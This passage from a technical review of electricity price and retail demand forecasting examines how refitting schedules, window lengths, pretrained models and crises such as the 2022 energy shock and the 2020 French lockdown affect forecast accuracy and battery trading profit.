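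| ARHNN | 57,918 | 11,250 | 2,938 |
| 182 most similar days | 58,282 | 9,584 | 2,574 |
| 364 most similar days | 58,167 | 10,909 | 2,864 |
| All days, weighted by similarity | 57,333 | 11,629 | 2,788 |
| Perfect forecast | 74,106 | 20,500 | 6,852 |

ARHNN looks better over the full four years than in a list of each year's winners. It earned the most in New England and was close to the best in Germany and Spain. The 728-day window earned the least in all three markets, so poor forecasts did reduce earnings. In Germany, though, the other six methods earned within 2% of each other, and their order by earnings has little to do with their RMSE.

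One reason is that the battery's profit depends mainly on choosing the right hours to buy and sell. A forecast that is €20 too high at every hour has a large RMSE but leads to almost the same choice of hours as a perfect forecast, while much smaller errors can cause a loss if they make the wrong hour look cheapest. Squaring the errors also gives great weight to price spikes, but a trader who already expects a large price difference will buy and sell at the same hours however high the spike is.

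Chance also plays a large role when there are few trades. In New England in 2021, each method made only about 7 to 16 trades (total profit divided by profit per trade), so one or two lucky days could have determined which method came first.

Profits differ more when forecasts differ more. In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), trading on a LASSO model's forecasts earned 15% to 42% more, depending on the battery, than trading with the same setting on a naive forecast based on day-ahead prices.

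Hirsch and Ziel (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* why profit is an unreliable way to rank forecasts. Different forecasts often lead to the same trades and the same profit, so comparing profits may not distinguish good forecasts from mediocre ones.

Some trading rules even reward misleading forecasts. In one common strategy, the trader offers to buy at a high percentile of the forecast distribution and sell at a low one, and trades only if the market accepts both offers. Suppose prices in the two hours are independent and the trader uses the 90th and 10th percentiles. With a correct forecast, the market accepts both offers 81% of the time. If the forecaster exaggerates the uncertainty, so that the stated 90th and 10th percentiles are really the 95th and 5th, the rate rises to 90%. If the additional trades are profitable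 on average, the trader earns more with the worse forecast. Serafin and Nitka's test avoids this flaw because their trader accepts whatever price the market sets.

Weron and Maciejowska's results also show that a better price forecast does not always increase profits. Their trader uses the predicted probability of a loss to decide whether to trade. The next table assumes a cost of €40 per megawatt-hour and gives profits as a share of those possible with a perfect forecast.

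| Market and method | One window | Averaged windows |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, historical simulation | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Germany, quantile regression machine | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Germany, multiple split | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| Spain, historical simulation | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Spain, quantile regression machine | 63.5% | 61.6% |
| Spain, multiple split | 63.4% | 67.0% |

Averaging improved the CRPS of the price forecasts by at least 5% in every row, but profits fell in two rows. For each method, Weron and Maciejowska set the highest acceptable probability of a loss to the value that gave the most profit over the test period. A real trader would have had to choose that limit beforehand, and differences of one or two percentage points could easily depend on the choice.

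For historical simulation in Spain, part of the explanation is that averaging improved the forecasts of individual hourly prices by 5.8% but slightly worsened the forecasts of the battery's profit, which depends on the difference between two prices. Weron and Maciejowska therefore recommend scoring the profit forecasts as well as the price forecasts.

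## How often to refit: controlled comparisons of schedules

Most of the backtests so far vary the data used to fit a model and keep the refitting schedule fixed. But the schedule can be chosen separately, so a forecaster could use the same window and re-estimate the model once a month instead of every day. This takes less computing time and may also keep the forecasts steadier, but the parameters get older between refits.

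### The cost of waiting

The drifting mean from the earlier theory gives a rough idea of this cost. Suppose again that the mean takes an independent random step with variance q in each period, and that the forecaster refits every k periods. The first forecast after a refit loses nothing. By the next forecast, the mean has taken one step that the estimate does not reflect, which adds q to the expected squared error. After j periods the addition is jq, because the variances of independent steps add up, and just before the next refit it is (k − 1)q. The average over the whole interval is:

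added error = q(k − 1)/2

The table illustrates this formula for a daily model with a noise variance of 1 and the best rolling window for each speed of drift. The values are not estimates for any real series.

| Refitting interval | Added error, q = 0.0004 | Rise in total MSFE, q = 0.0004 | Rise in total MSFE, q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.0012 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30 days | 0.0058 | 0.6% | 46% |
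| 91 days | 0.018 | 1.8% | 144% |
| 364 days | 0.073 | 7% | 580% |

When drift is slow, refitting monthly instead of daily reduces forecast accuracy about as much as using a window half or twice the best length. Even a week's delay in refitting reduces accuracy substantially when drift is fast.

The added error does not depend on the window length, so under this kind of drift the best window is the same however often the forecaster refits. The best window is still useful for choosing a schedule, because both depend on q. If the best rolling window has R observations, refitting every k periods raises its excess error by a fraction 3(k − 1)/(4R). For a best window of 87 days, the increase is 5% with weekly refits and 25% with monthly ones. For 364 days, it is 1% and 6%. A relation stable enough to justify a year of data therefore rarely needs daily refits.

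The formula also holds on average if the mean jumps occasionally instead of drifting. In the earlier example, with a jump of one noise standard deviation about every 2,500 days, yearly refits again add 0.073 to the MSFE on average. They add nothing almost all of the time, but after a jump the MSFE roughly doubles until the next refit, which is half a year away on average. A one-year backtest would have an 86% chance of containing no jump, and would then show no added error from waiting.

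### Inputs that adapt without a refit

Old parameters do less harm if the model's inputs include recent values of the series, as in the electricity models that include recent prices. If a sales forecast gives a weight of 0.9 to the average of the last 28 days, then 28 days after a lasting shift in sales it misses only a tenth of the shift. Because the MSFE squares the errors, the shift then adds only 1% as much to it as it would if the forecast ignored recent sales, even without a refit.

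Recent sales can't compensate for every change. If customers become more sensitive to prices, last month's average is little help in predicting the effect of next week's discount, and only a refit can correct the coefficient on price.

### Ten models on retail sales

Zanotti compares refitting schedules for ten global models on two datasets, M5 and VN1. A global model learns one set of parameters from all the series in a dataset, while a local model learns from a single series. M5 has 28,298 usable daily series, each with the sales of one product in one Walmart store between 2011 and 2016. VN1 has 15,053 weekly series from 2020 to 2024, mostly from online sellers.

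The test period is one year in each dataset, and every model uses an expanding window. On M5, the models forecast the next 28 days from every day of the test period, with refitting intervals of 7 to 364 days. On VN1, they forecast 13 weeks ahead, with intervals of 1 to 52 weeks. At the longest interval in each dataset, the models are fitted only once.

The table shows the M5 results. Errors are root mean squared scaled errors (RMSSE), which divide each series' RMSE by the typical size of its past changes so that products with large and small sales count equally. Quantile loss measures how well the forecasts predict the range of sales, and changes in it are relative to weekly refits.

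| Model | RMSSE, every 7 days | RMSSE, every 30 days | RMSSE, once | Quantile loss, every 30 days | Quantile loss, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.759 | +0.4% | +2.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | +0.8% | +3.7% |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | +0.4% | +2.0% |
| CatBoost | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | −2.1% | −3.5% |
| MLP | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | +1.1% | +5.3% |
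| TCN | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.845 | +1.1% | +4.4% |
| NBEATSx | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.797 | +2.7% | +5.3% |
| NHITS | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.807 | +0.4% | +4.5% |

XGBoost and CatBoost are tree models, as is LightGBM, and the last four models are neural networks. Going a full year without a refit did not raise the RMSSE for seven of the eight models. For CatBoost, the exception, the worst schedule was only 2.3% worse than weekly refits.

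The linear and tree models use past sales and rolling averages as inputs, and the neural networks also use past sales, so most of these models can follow a change in a product's sales without being refitted. This probably explains much of the result.

Less frequent refitting harms predicted ranges more than point forecasts. Zanotti builds these ranges with conformal prediction, which uses the spread of a model's errors on a validation sample as the margin around new forecasts. For M5, that sample covers 112 days. The models stay unchanged between refits, so the margins probably become outdated too. Recalculating them from the latest errors, without re-estimating the model, might avoid part of the loss.

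#### Weekly sales from online sellers

On VN1, less frequent refitting often seems to improve forecasts. Estimating each model once instead of refitting it weekly lowers the RMSSE by about 15% for both NBEATSx (from 1.704 to 1.456) and NHITS (from 1.705 to 1.451).

It would be surprising if old parameters were really that much better than new ones. The networks may have learned misleading patterns from the later data, or the first training run may have been lucky, since training a neural network involves chance. Having many series doesn't protect against this, because one good or bad run affects all 15,053 of them at once.

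Other models forecast VN1 too poorly to be much use for comparing schedules. Linear regression has an RMSSE above 7. Two different networks, LSTM and TCN, have the same RMSSE of 1.960 at every refit interval, which suggests that their central forecasts hardly depend on the data. Their quantile loss still rises by 12% to 13% without refits, and the quantile loss of a random forest, another tree method, rises by 9%.

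#### Does each series need its own schedule?

Zanotti also identifies the refitting interval with the lowest RMSSE for each series. It is typically three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. The best intervals for quantile loss are shorter, around two weeks on M5 and around four weeks on VN1.

This calculation picks the winning intervals with hindsight. If all ten intervals were equally good, chance would scatter the winners across the list. The middle of the VN1 list is between six and eight weeks, so the VN1 result is close to what chance alone could produce. The middle of the M5 list is between 60 and 90 days, so the shorter winning intervals in M5 may indicate that some products benefit from newer parameters. But the winning interval does not show how large the benefit is, and a global model has to follow one schedule for all its series anyway.

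### Computing time and cost

According to Zanotti, refitting monthly instead of weekly often cuts computing time by 75%. On M5, the reduction is 70% to 72% for linear regression and the tree models but only 25% to 38% for the neural networks.

This is because these times include forecasting as well as estimation. The MLP, the simplest network, took 17,583 seconds with 52 estimations over the year and 10,639 seconds with one. Each estimation therefore took about 136 seconds, and the daily forecasts took about 10,500 seconds, or 60% of the time under the weekly schedule. For the linear and tree models, forecasting took only 5% to 8% of the time. VN1 has weekly data and needs fewer forecasts, so monthly refits save 61% to 75% of the time for every model.

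Zanotti converts these times into costs for a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, assuming cloud computing costs $3.50 an hour. For daily data, the average model costs about $755,000 with weekly refits, $380,000 with monthly refits and $270,000 with a single estimation. The choice of model matters at least as much as the refit schedule. With weekly refits, XGBoost costs almost $1 million less than LightGBM and has a 2% lower RMSSE.

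The savings are larger when averaging several models, because each refit means estimating all of them. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) tests averages of two to five of the same models on the same data. The average cost on M5 falls from about $2.25 million with weekly refits to $500,000 with no refits. The RMSSE hardly changes if the averages combine the most accurate models, and rises by less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1 if they combine the fastest ones.

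A forecaster could also use the saved time to fit a second model. Refitting both XGBoost and LightGBM monthly takes about 17,700 seconds, not much more than the 15,400 seconds for refitting XGBoost alone weekly. On M5, adding the second model would bring little benefit. With weekly refits, averaging the two models gives an RMSSE of 0.741, compared with 0.739 for XGBoost alone, and lowers quantile loss by only about 1%.

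### Old parameters or old data

Local models seem at first to need refitting much more often than global ones. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, includes 2,557 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, covering finance, industry and other fields. On these series, the RMSSE of exponential smoothing rises from 1.606 with weekly refits to 5.449 when the model is estimated only once, while that of a global linear regression rises only from 1.578 to 1.584. Zanotti concludes that global models are more robust because they learn from many series.

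A simpler explanation is that, without refits, exponential smoothing took in no new data, while the linear regression kept receiving the latest values as inputs. Exponential smoothing normally adjusts its estimate of the current level after every observation, even if its parameters stay the same. In this experiment it evidently didn't, since its forecast for any given date never changed during the year when it wasn't refitted.

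A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the series behave like random walks, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of days between the last observation used and the day being forecast. For 28-day forecasts made with current data, that gap averages 14.5 days. Weekly refits add an average of 3 days to it, and a single estimation adds 181.5. The RMSE should be higher with a single estimation than with weekly refits by a factor of √(196/17.5), or about 3.3. The next table compares such predictions with the actual errors of exponential smoothing.

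| Refitting interval | RMSSE relative to weekly refits | Predicted from the age of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 days | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 90 days | 1.89 | 1.84 |
| 180 days | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| 364 days | 3.39 | 3.35 |

The age of the data can explain almost all of the increase, even if outdated parameters added nothing. The experiment therefore shows that exponential smoothing needs new data but can use it without re-estimating its parameters. On M5, where many products' sales fluctuate around a fairly steady level, a year without new data raised the method's RMSSE by only 5%.

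Spiliotis and Petropoulos give better evidence on local models because they separate the kinds of update. Using large sets of monthly and daily series, they find that intermediate schedules can match a complete update, and they report similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

#### Steadier forecasts

Frequent changes in a forecast can be a problem in themselves. If a retailer has already ordered stock for a day four weeks away, a new forecast for that day may mean changing the order. Zanotti measures these changes by comparing forecasts for the same date made at consecutive forecast origins.

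On M5, refitting less often makes forecasts more stable for only some models. Going from weekly refits to none reduces the average revision by 81% for CatBoost and by more than 99% for TCN, but it makes almost no difference for XGBoost and LightGBM and increases the average revision by 11% for the MLP.

Small revisions can also be a bad sign. Without refits, the TCN's forecasts hardly changed even though it received new sales figures every day, so it must have been nearly insensitive to them. It was also the second least accurate of the eight global models on M5.

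### Retail sales compared with markets that break

Zanotti assumes that demand is stable and suggests that the results may not hold where it isn't. Each test also covers a single year, so it could easily miss the kind of rare jump described above.

The experiments' expanding window can also make refitting look less useful than it would be with a shorter window. Suppose the mean of a series shifts at the start of the test year, after two years of history. Without refits, the estimate misses the whole shift all year. With an expanding window and daily refits, the new data make up only a third of the sample by the end of the year, so refitting removes a third of the excess error over the year. With a 364-day rolling window, it would remove two thirds.

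Zanotti also leaves out the series with the most extreme values of each measure, about 0.5% of the total. This is a common way to stop a few products from dominating an average, but it may remove some of the products whose sales changed most abruptly.

Finally, a global retail model learns from thousands of products, and many of their changes are unrelated, so the shared parameters barely need to change if one product suddenly becomes popular. In an electricity market, a jump in the gas price can affect all 24 hours of the day at once, and there is no large group of unaffected series for which the old parameters still work.

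Zanotti proposes, for future research, monitoring the errors and refitting only when they exceed a threshold, instead of on a fixed schedule. In the monitoring test by Eklund and colleagues, however, the alarm came too late to improve the forecasts much. A forecaster could still use an alarm in addition to regular refits.

### Refitting electricity models

None of the electricity studies discussed so far varies only the refitting interval. Daily refitting is mostly a convention in this field, and researchers tend to refit less often when a model takes longer to estimate. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, forecast Indian day-ahead prices for a battery owner. They refit their LASSO and tree models every week. They refit another group of models, which learn from the trading decisions that the forecasts lead to, every 28 days.

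The convention of refitting daily does no harm when the model is fast. Re-estimating LEAR, the standard regression benchmark, takes at most about 25 seconds, so a year of daily refits takes at most about two and a half hours. At Zanotti's price of $3.50 an hour, that costs about $9, which is worth paying even if daily refits help only after an occasional structural break.

For slower models, training long enough at each refit may matter more than refitting often. Mukherjee and Panda retrained one of their models every 28 days over a validation year and varied the number of training steps per refit. With 150 steps, its forecasts were off by an average of 2,449 rupees per megawatt-hour after positive and negative errors cancelled out. With 5,000 steps, this average error fell to 427 rupees, and the profit lost compared with a perfect forecast fell by 31%.

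With too few training steps, the parameters did not move far enough. Between July and October 2022, the constant in an ordinary regression fell from 5,900 to 1,200 rupees as new data came in, while the constant in the briefly trained model changed much less. A recently refitted model can therefore still have outdated parameters. The longer training took less than seven minutes for the whole year, so there was little reason to shorten it.

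### Pretrained models with a moving input

Foundation models need no refitting in the usual sense, because they are pretrained and forecasters can use them without changing their internal parameters (weights). In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron test nine such models on day-ahead prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025.

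Three of them are versions of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. Its developers trained it on artificial datasets so that it learned the general task of inferring a relation from examples. To forecast tomorrow's 9 a.m. price, the forecaster gives it a table of 9 a.m. prices and predictors (such as expected demand, renewable output and fuel prices) for past days, along with tomorrow's predictors. TabPFN then produces a probability distribution for tomorrow's price in a single calculation.

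The table contains the latest 1,449 days, almost four years. Every day, the newest day enters and the oldest drops out, so the table acts as a rolling window. The model's weights stay the same, but it takes the relation between demand and price from the table, so its forecasts adapt to new data every day.

TabPFN's weights stay fixed, like the least-squares formula in ordinary regression, which produces new coefficients when the forecaster applies it to new data. Giving TabPFN the same 1,449 days throughout the five-year test and changing only tomorrow's predictors would be equivalent to estimating a model only once.

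#### Comparison with a network retrained every day

Lipiecki and Weron compare TabPFN with two models designed for electricity prices: LEAR, averaged over four windows, and a distributional neural network, which predicts a probability distribution. Every day, they retrain four versions of the network on the latest 1,449 days and combine their forecasts. They choose the network's settings only once a year because each search involves 2,000 trials. To save time during the search, they re-estimate the weights only every 28 days.

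The network and two of the TabPFN versions receive the same past data and predictors, so neither has the advantage of a more recent window. All three TabPFN versions were significantly more accurate than both benchmarks in every market, as measured by MAE, RMSE and, for the whole distribution, CRPS. None of the other six pretrained models did this consistently, so a moving input is not enough by itself to beat the benchmarks.

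The result shows that a model with constant weights can beat one that is retrained every day, but not that the daily retraining was useless, because the models also differ in size, structure and prior training. The larger TabPFN versions have 58 million parameters, compared with 0.4 million for the network. To measure the value of retraining, Lipiecki and Weron would also have had to test the same network when it was retrained less often.

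Greater accuracy also did not always mean more profit from trading with a battery. TabPFN earned the most under riskier strategies, but the network retrained daily earned more when the trader accepted less risk.

#### Window length and retraining still matter

A forecaster who uses a pretrained model still has to decide how much past data to supply, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of an estimation window. Lipiecki and Weron give Moirai-2, another pretrained model, only the last 364 days of hourly prices. They give Mitra, which also works with tables, 1,085 days because they reserve the remaining year for estimating its margins of error.

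TabPFN may be less sensitive to old data than a regression that weights all days equally. It can compare tomorrow's conditions with those of individual past days, so it could learn to rely more on similar days, as the nearest-neighbour methods do explicitly. Testing it with several input lengths would show how much this helps.

Forecasters can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing to train it on data from their own market. Lipiecki and Weron describe an earlier study of four European markets in which fine-tuning an older version of Moirai made its predicted probabilities more reliable. Forecasters who fine-tune a model still have to decide when to do it again.

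Backtests of pretrained models carry an additional risk, because a model's training data may include the prices it is supposed to forecast. Lipiecki and Weron mention a model for European electricity prices whose training data run through 2024, which rules it out for a test from 2021 to 2025. TabPFN avoids this problem because its training data are entirely artificial.

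## When the market itself changed: the energy crisis and the pandemic

German day-ahead prices averaged about €40 per megawatt-hour until Europe's energy crisis began in late 2021. They rose above €800 at times in 2022 and have averaged slightly less than €100 since 2023, according to *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting* (2024). Gas prices explain much of the rise. In Ben Amor and Ziel's data for *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the median gas price was about €16 per megawatt-hour from October 2018 to mid-January 2022, and the peak over the next three years was €310.

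The relation between electricity and gas prices seems to have changed along with the prices themselves, so even a model with the gas price as an input would probably have needed new parameters. In Ben Amor and Ziel's linear regression on standardised variables, the gas coefficient falls from 0.42 in January 2022 to 0.01 in July 2023. The comparison is rough, because fuel prices move together and a regression can't separate their effects well.

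Singapore, which depends on imported gas, shows a similar break. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, test for changes in how much each input contributes to price forecasts. The date they detect most often is September 2021.

### Errors before, during and after the crisis

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, forecast German prices from January 2021 to January 2024. Their model adds a linear regression to a small neural network that captures nonlinear relationships. The benchmarks are LEAR, a deep neural network from the same software library, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which sums one smooth curve for each input. El Mahtout and Ziel date the crisis from 1 September 2021 to 15 January 2023. Errors are in euros per megawatt-hour.

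| Model | MAE before | MAE during | MAE after | RMSE during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part plus small network | 6.19 | 24.81 | 12.27 | 34.52 |
| Weighted combination of ten such models | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 | 33.62 |
| LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 | 44.73 |
| Deep neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 | 43.81 |
| GAM with online updating | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 | 46.68 |

During the crisis, every model's MAE was at least four times as high as before. The combination's MAE was 18% lower than that of the deep neural network, the best benchmark, and its RMSE was 23% lower. A single model of the new type had an MAE 17% lower and an RMSE 21% lower than the network's.

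#### What online learning contributed

El Mahtout and Ziel use a form of online learning, which means updating a model's parameters as new data arrive instead of estimating them from scratch. They train the model once on an initial window. Each day after that, they start from the previous day's parameters and make ten passes over the most recent data.

Data that have left this update window still affect the forecast through the parameters they helped to set, but their influence fades, much as it does under exponential weighting. If each daily update closed a tenth of the gap between the current parameters and those that best fit the recent data, about 4% of the original gap would remain after 30 days.

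El Mahtout and Ziel also retrained the single model from scratch every day to measure what online learning adds. Over the two years from January 2023, online learning lowered the MAE by 3%, from 12.78 to 12.39, and cut the computing time from 278 seconds to 39. Most of the model's advantage therefore seems to come from its form and tuning, although this test did not cover the crisis.

Updating on the newest day alone failed, with an MAE of about 27, because a single day is too noisy to guide the parameters. The GAM also updates its estimates without refitting from scratch, but it had the highest errors during the crisis.

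#### Why the benchmarks had only one year of data

In their main test, which starts in January 2023, El Mahtout and Ziel train LEAR and the deep neural network on two years of data. For the test that includes the crisis, they shorten the window to one year because their dataset begins on 1 October 2018, only 838 days before the first forecast, and tuning the neural network takes some of those days. LEAR has no separate tuning stage, so they could have kept its window at two years.

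The shorter window probably put LEAR at a disadvantage, because the model has about 250 inputs for each hour, including all 24 prices from four earlier days, and a one-year window provides only 364 observations. Agrawal and O'Sullivan found estimates unstable in a similar case, with 247 inputs and 273 days. But a shorter window also adapts faster when prices surge, so its net effect during the crisis could be positive or negative.

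Both benchmarks also use a single window, whereas the usual LEAR benchmark averages forecasts from four. The reductions of 18% and 23% are therefore relative to these particular versions, and a LEAR that averaged four windows might have narrowed the gap.

### Crisis data in the window

A rolling window adapts slowly to a crisis, and the crisis data then take just as long to drop out of it. The table shows the share of crisis data in windows of different lengths for a 502-day crisis, following El Mahtout and Ziel's dating.

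| Forecast origin | 56 days | 364 days | 728 days | 1,456 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days into the crisis | 54% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 180 days into the crisis | 100% | 49% | 25% | 12% |
| 364 days into the crisis | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Last day of the crisis | 100% | 100% | 69% | 34% |
| 30 days afterwards | 46% | 92% | 69% | 34% |
| 180 days afterwards | 0% | 51% | 69% | 34% |
| 364 days afterwards | 0% | 0% | 50% | 34% |

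Suppose the normal price jumps from €50 to €250 and later falls to €100, and the forecaster predicts it with the average of the past 364 days. The forecast is €184 too low 30 days into the crisis and €101 too low after 180 days. The error disappears after a full year. Once the crisis ends, the forecast is €138 too high after 30 days and €76 too high after 180 days.

Adding recent prices or fuel costs as inputs would remove much of this error, but not all of it, because the coefficients would still be estimated partly from noisier crisis data. Suppose the true coefficients never changed, but the noise had a standard deviation of €40 in the crisis and €10 afterwards. A regression with 15 coefficients, estimated 180 days after the crisis on a 364-day window, would have an MSFE about 25% higher than one estimated on the 180 calm days alone.

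Long windows keep crisis data for years. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) uses a rolling window of 1,456 days for German prices. A forecaster using a window of that length will still have some crisis data in it until January 2027.

#### Did crisis data make later forecasts worse?

At first sight, El Mahtout and Ziel's results fit this pattern. Their combination's MAE was 9% lower than the best benchmark's before the crisis, 18% lower during it and 30% lower afterwards. Over the year after the crisis, the benchmarks' one-year window went from containing only crisis data to containing none.

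But part of the widening gap probably comes from how they set up the deep neural network. With a two-year window, the network's MAE averaged 13.95 over the two years from January 2023. If it had been 17.73 in the first year, as it was with the one-year window, it would have had to fall to about 10.2 in the second, although no model in the main test averaged less than 11.5 over the two years. Ben Amor and Ziel's version of the same network had an MAE of 13.8 in 2023 and 15.6 in 2024.

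The two-year version was therefore probably much more accurate in 2023. This may be because a longer window can contain a smaller share of crisis data just after a long crisis, since it still includes some of the calm period before it. In the table, 30 days after the crisis, crisis data make up 92% of the one-year window and 69% of the two-year window. The network's settings may also have mattered, since El Mahtout and Ziel chose them for the one-year version using data from before 2021 and kept them for three years.

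Serafin and Nitka's German results offer clearer support. Averaging six windows gave a lower RMSE than the 728-day window alone, by 13% in 2022, 18% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. Giving more weight to recent data helped most in 2023, the first year after the crisis, and least in 2024, when most of the crisis data had left the window.

The evidence from short windows is weaker. Michalakopoulos and colleagues report that windows of 45 and 60 days tended to beat 90 days in winter and spring, and they suggest that the longest window contained outdated trends. But they do not seem to have tested all the windows on the same days.

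Comparisons with a naive forecast are also hard to interpret. In Ben Amor and Ziel's tests, LEAR's MAE was lower than that of a forecast repeating last week's prices by 60% in 2022, 47% in 2023 and 49% in 2024. The gap was probably widest in 2022 because the price level was moving fast, which made last week's prices an especially poor guide and every model look good by comparison. Outdated parameters could also explain the later decline, but then LEAR should have recovered more in 2024.

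#### Settings tuned on a crisis

Crisis data can also affect a model through its settings. Ben Amor and Ziel tuned their main model once on 2021 and 2022 and once on 2022 alone, then tested both versions on 2023 and 2024. The version tuned only on the crisis year had an RMSE of 25.0, compared with 22.8 for the version tuned on both years. The first version also had half as much tuning data, so the difference may not be due to the crisis alone.

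The best length for the update window also changed with the tuning period. When Ben Amor and Ziel tuned the model on the two years before mid-January 2022, the best length was 67 days, and they conclude that short windows help a model follow a changing market. When the tuning data included 2022, the best length was 358 days. The crisis may not be the only reason for the longer window, because the second tuning also produced a larger network, which may need more data.

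### The 2020 lockdown in France

The first COVID-19 lockdowns changed electricity demand abruptly. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares a generalized additive model (GAM) left unchanged since August 2019 with versions that adapt to new data. The GAM uses temperature, the calendar, and demand from one day and one week earlier, with a separate model for each half-hour of the day.

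In most of the adaptive versions, the curves keep their shape, but the forecaster multiplies each by a coefficient that changes over time. The forecaster then has to update only about ten numbers instead of every parameter of every curve. This can be done with exponential weights or with a Kalman filter, which corrects the coefficients after each forecast error by an amount that depends on how uncertain they are.

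If the filter models the coefficients as constant, their estimated uncertainty shrinks with every observation, and new errors eventually hardly change the estimates. Similarly, one new value moves an average of 2,800 past values by only about 1/2,800 of the latest error. Obst and colleagues therefore also test resetting the uncertainty to a high value on 16 March 2020, so that the next few errors change the estimates substantially.

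The table shows the mean absolute percentage error.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM left unchanged | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential weights | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| The same, with a reset | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
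| The same, with a reset | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM with all parameters adjusted daily | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM with changes learned from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination of 12 methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the best single method reduced the unchanged GAM's error by 43%. Resetting the coefficients mattered more than letting them drift. Drift without a reset lowered the error from 4.81% to 3.66%, while resetting constant coefficients lowered it to 2.79%. The forecasters knew when to reset because the government had announced the date of the break.

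Exponential weights reacted too slowly, probably because Obst and colleagues chose the forgetting factor on data from before the lockdown. A forgetting factor that works well in calm periods can discount old data far too slowly in a crisis.

Including recent demand as an input was not enough to keep the forecasts accurate. The GAM with fixed parameters received the previous day's demand, but it had learned how demand normally changes from one day of the week to the next. With most businesses closed, demand on every day looked more like a Saturday's, and that pattern no longer held. When Obst and colleagues adjusted all the parameters, the coefficients on the previous day's demand changed most, falling for Mondays and rising for Saturdays.

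#### Information from outside France

On the first day of the French lockdown, no French estimation window contained any lockdown data. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues estimated how the coefficients had changed there, scaled the changes to French demand and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted model had an RMSE of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the drifting filter with a reset and 3,005 for the unchanged GAM.

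Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the version based on Italy lost its advantage and did worse than the model left alone.

The combination also includes a model that treats every day as a Saturday. On its own, this model had a high error of 6.09% in the first month, but it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. Including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The idea came partly from looking at demand during the lockdown, so a forecaster might not have thought of it in the first days.

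Obst and colleagues do not test a GAM re-estimated on a rolling window. Their results therefore show how much accuracy a model loses when it isn't updated, but not how much an adaptive method gains over regular refits. They also use actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes all the errors smaller than they would have been in practice.

A rolling window would have caused its own problem a year later. In mid-March 2021, a 364-day window contained almost the entire first lockdown and no other spring, so its only April data were highly unusual.

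### Remedies other than a shorter window

#### Fuel prices as inputs

A model that includes gas and coal prices can account for high prices on days when fuel was expensive, so there is less need to discard those days. Ben Amor and Ziel test the two standard benchmarks with and without fuel and carbon prices. The table shows how much adding these prices changed the RMSE.

| Model | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
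|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR | −9.7% | −2.0% | +0.4% |
| Deep neural network | −2.5% | −9.6% | +7.0% |

Fuel prices helped LEAR most when they were changing most, but they helped the neural network most in the following year, perhaps because they let it tell leftover crisis days from calm ones. By 2024 they no longer improved either model's RMSE. An input can therefore be valuable in a crisis even if it doesn't improve forecasts in a backtest on calm years.

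#### Limiting the influence of extreme prices

Compressing large values reduces the influence of crisis prices on the estimates. *Short-Term Electricity Price Forecasting with Recurrent Regimes and Structural Breaks* (de Marcos, Bunn and colleagues, 2020) does this for its linear benchmarks by replacing a price n standard deviations above the mean with log(1 + n/3). The transformed value of a price ten standard deviations above the mean is only about five times that of a price one standard deviation above it.

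El Mahtout and Ziel limit the influence of extremes in another way, by training their networks to minimise absolute errors. Neither this nor a transformation corrects coefficients that have changed, and a transformation also suits isolated spikes better than a crisis in which prices stay high for more than a year.

#### Returning to similar periods

De Marcos and colleagues argue that the most relevant data may not be the most recent, because market conditions recur. They forecast prices in Spain and Portugal for 2017, a year that began with cold weather, low renewable output, high gas prices and closed nuclear plants in France. The highest price was €102, up from €75 the year before.

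The method starts with 13 months of data, divides them at estimated breaks, and keeps the periods whose average price lies within one standard deviation of the latest period's average. It then adds individual hours that resemble the hours to be forecast in temperature, in the demand left after wind and solar output, and in a price estimated by a model of power-plant costs. A neural network makes the final forecast.

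| Data used | Average length, winter | Average length, year | MAE, winter | MAE, summer | MAE, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days, fewer in winter | 37 days | 99 days | 4.76 | 2.07 | 3.28 |
| Periods with similar prices | 153 days | 254 days | 4.27 | 2.06 | 2.98 |
| The same, plus similar hours | 289 days | 327 days | 4.13 | 2.05 | 2.93 |

In the turbulent winter, selecting 153 days gave a lower error than cutting the window to 37 days. The method also generally excluded crisis data from the January price peak when forecasting later in the year. In the calm summer, the choice of data hardly mattered.

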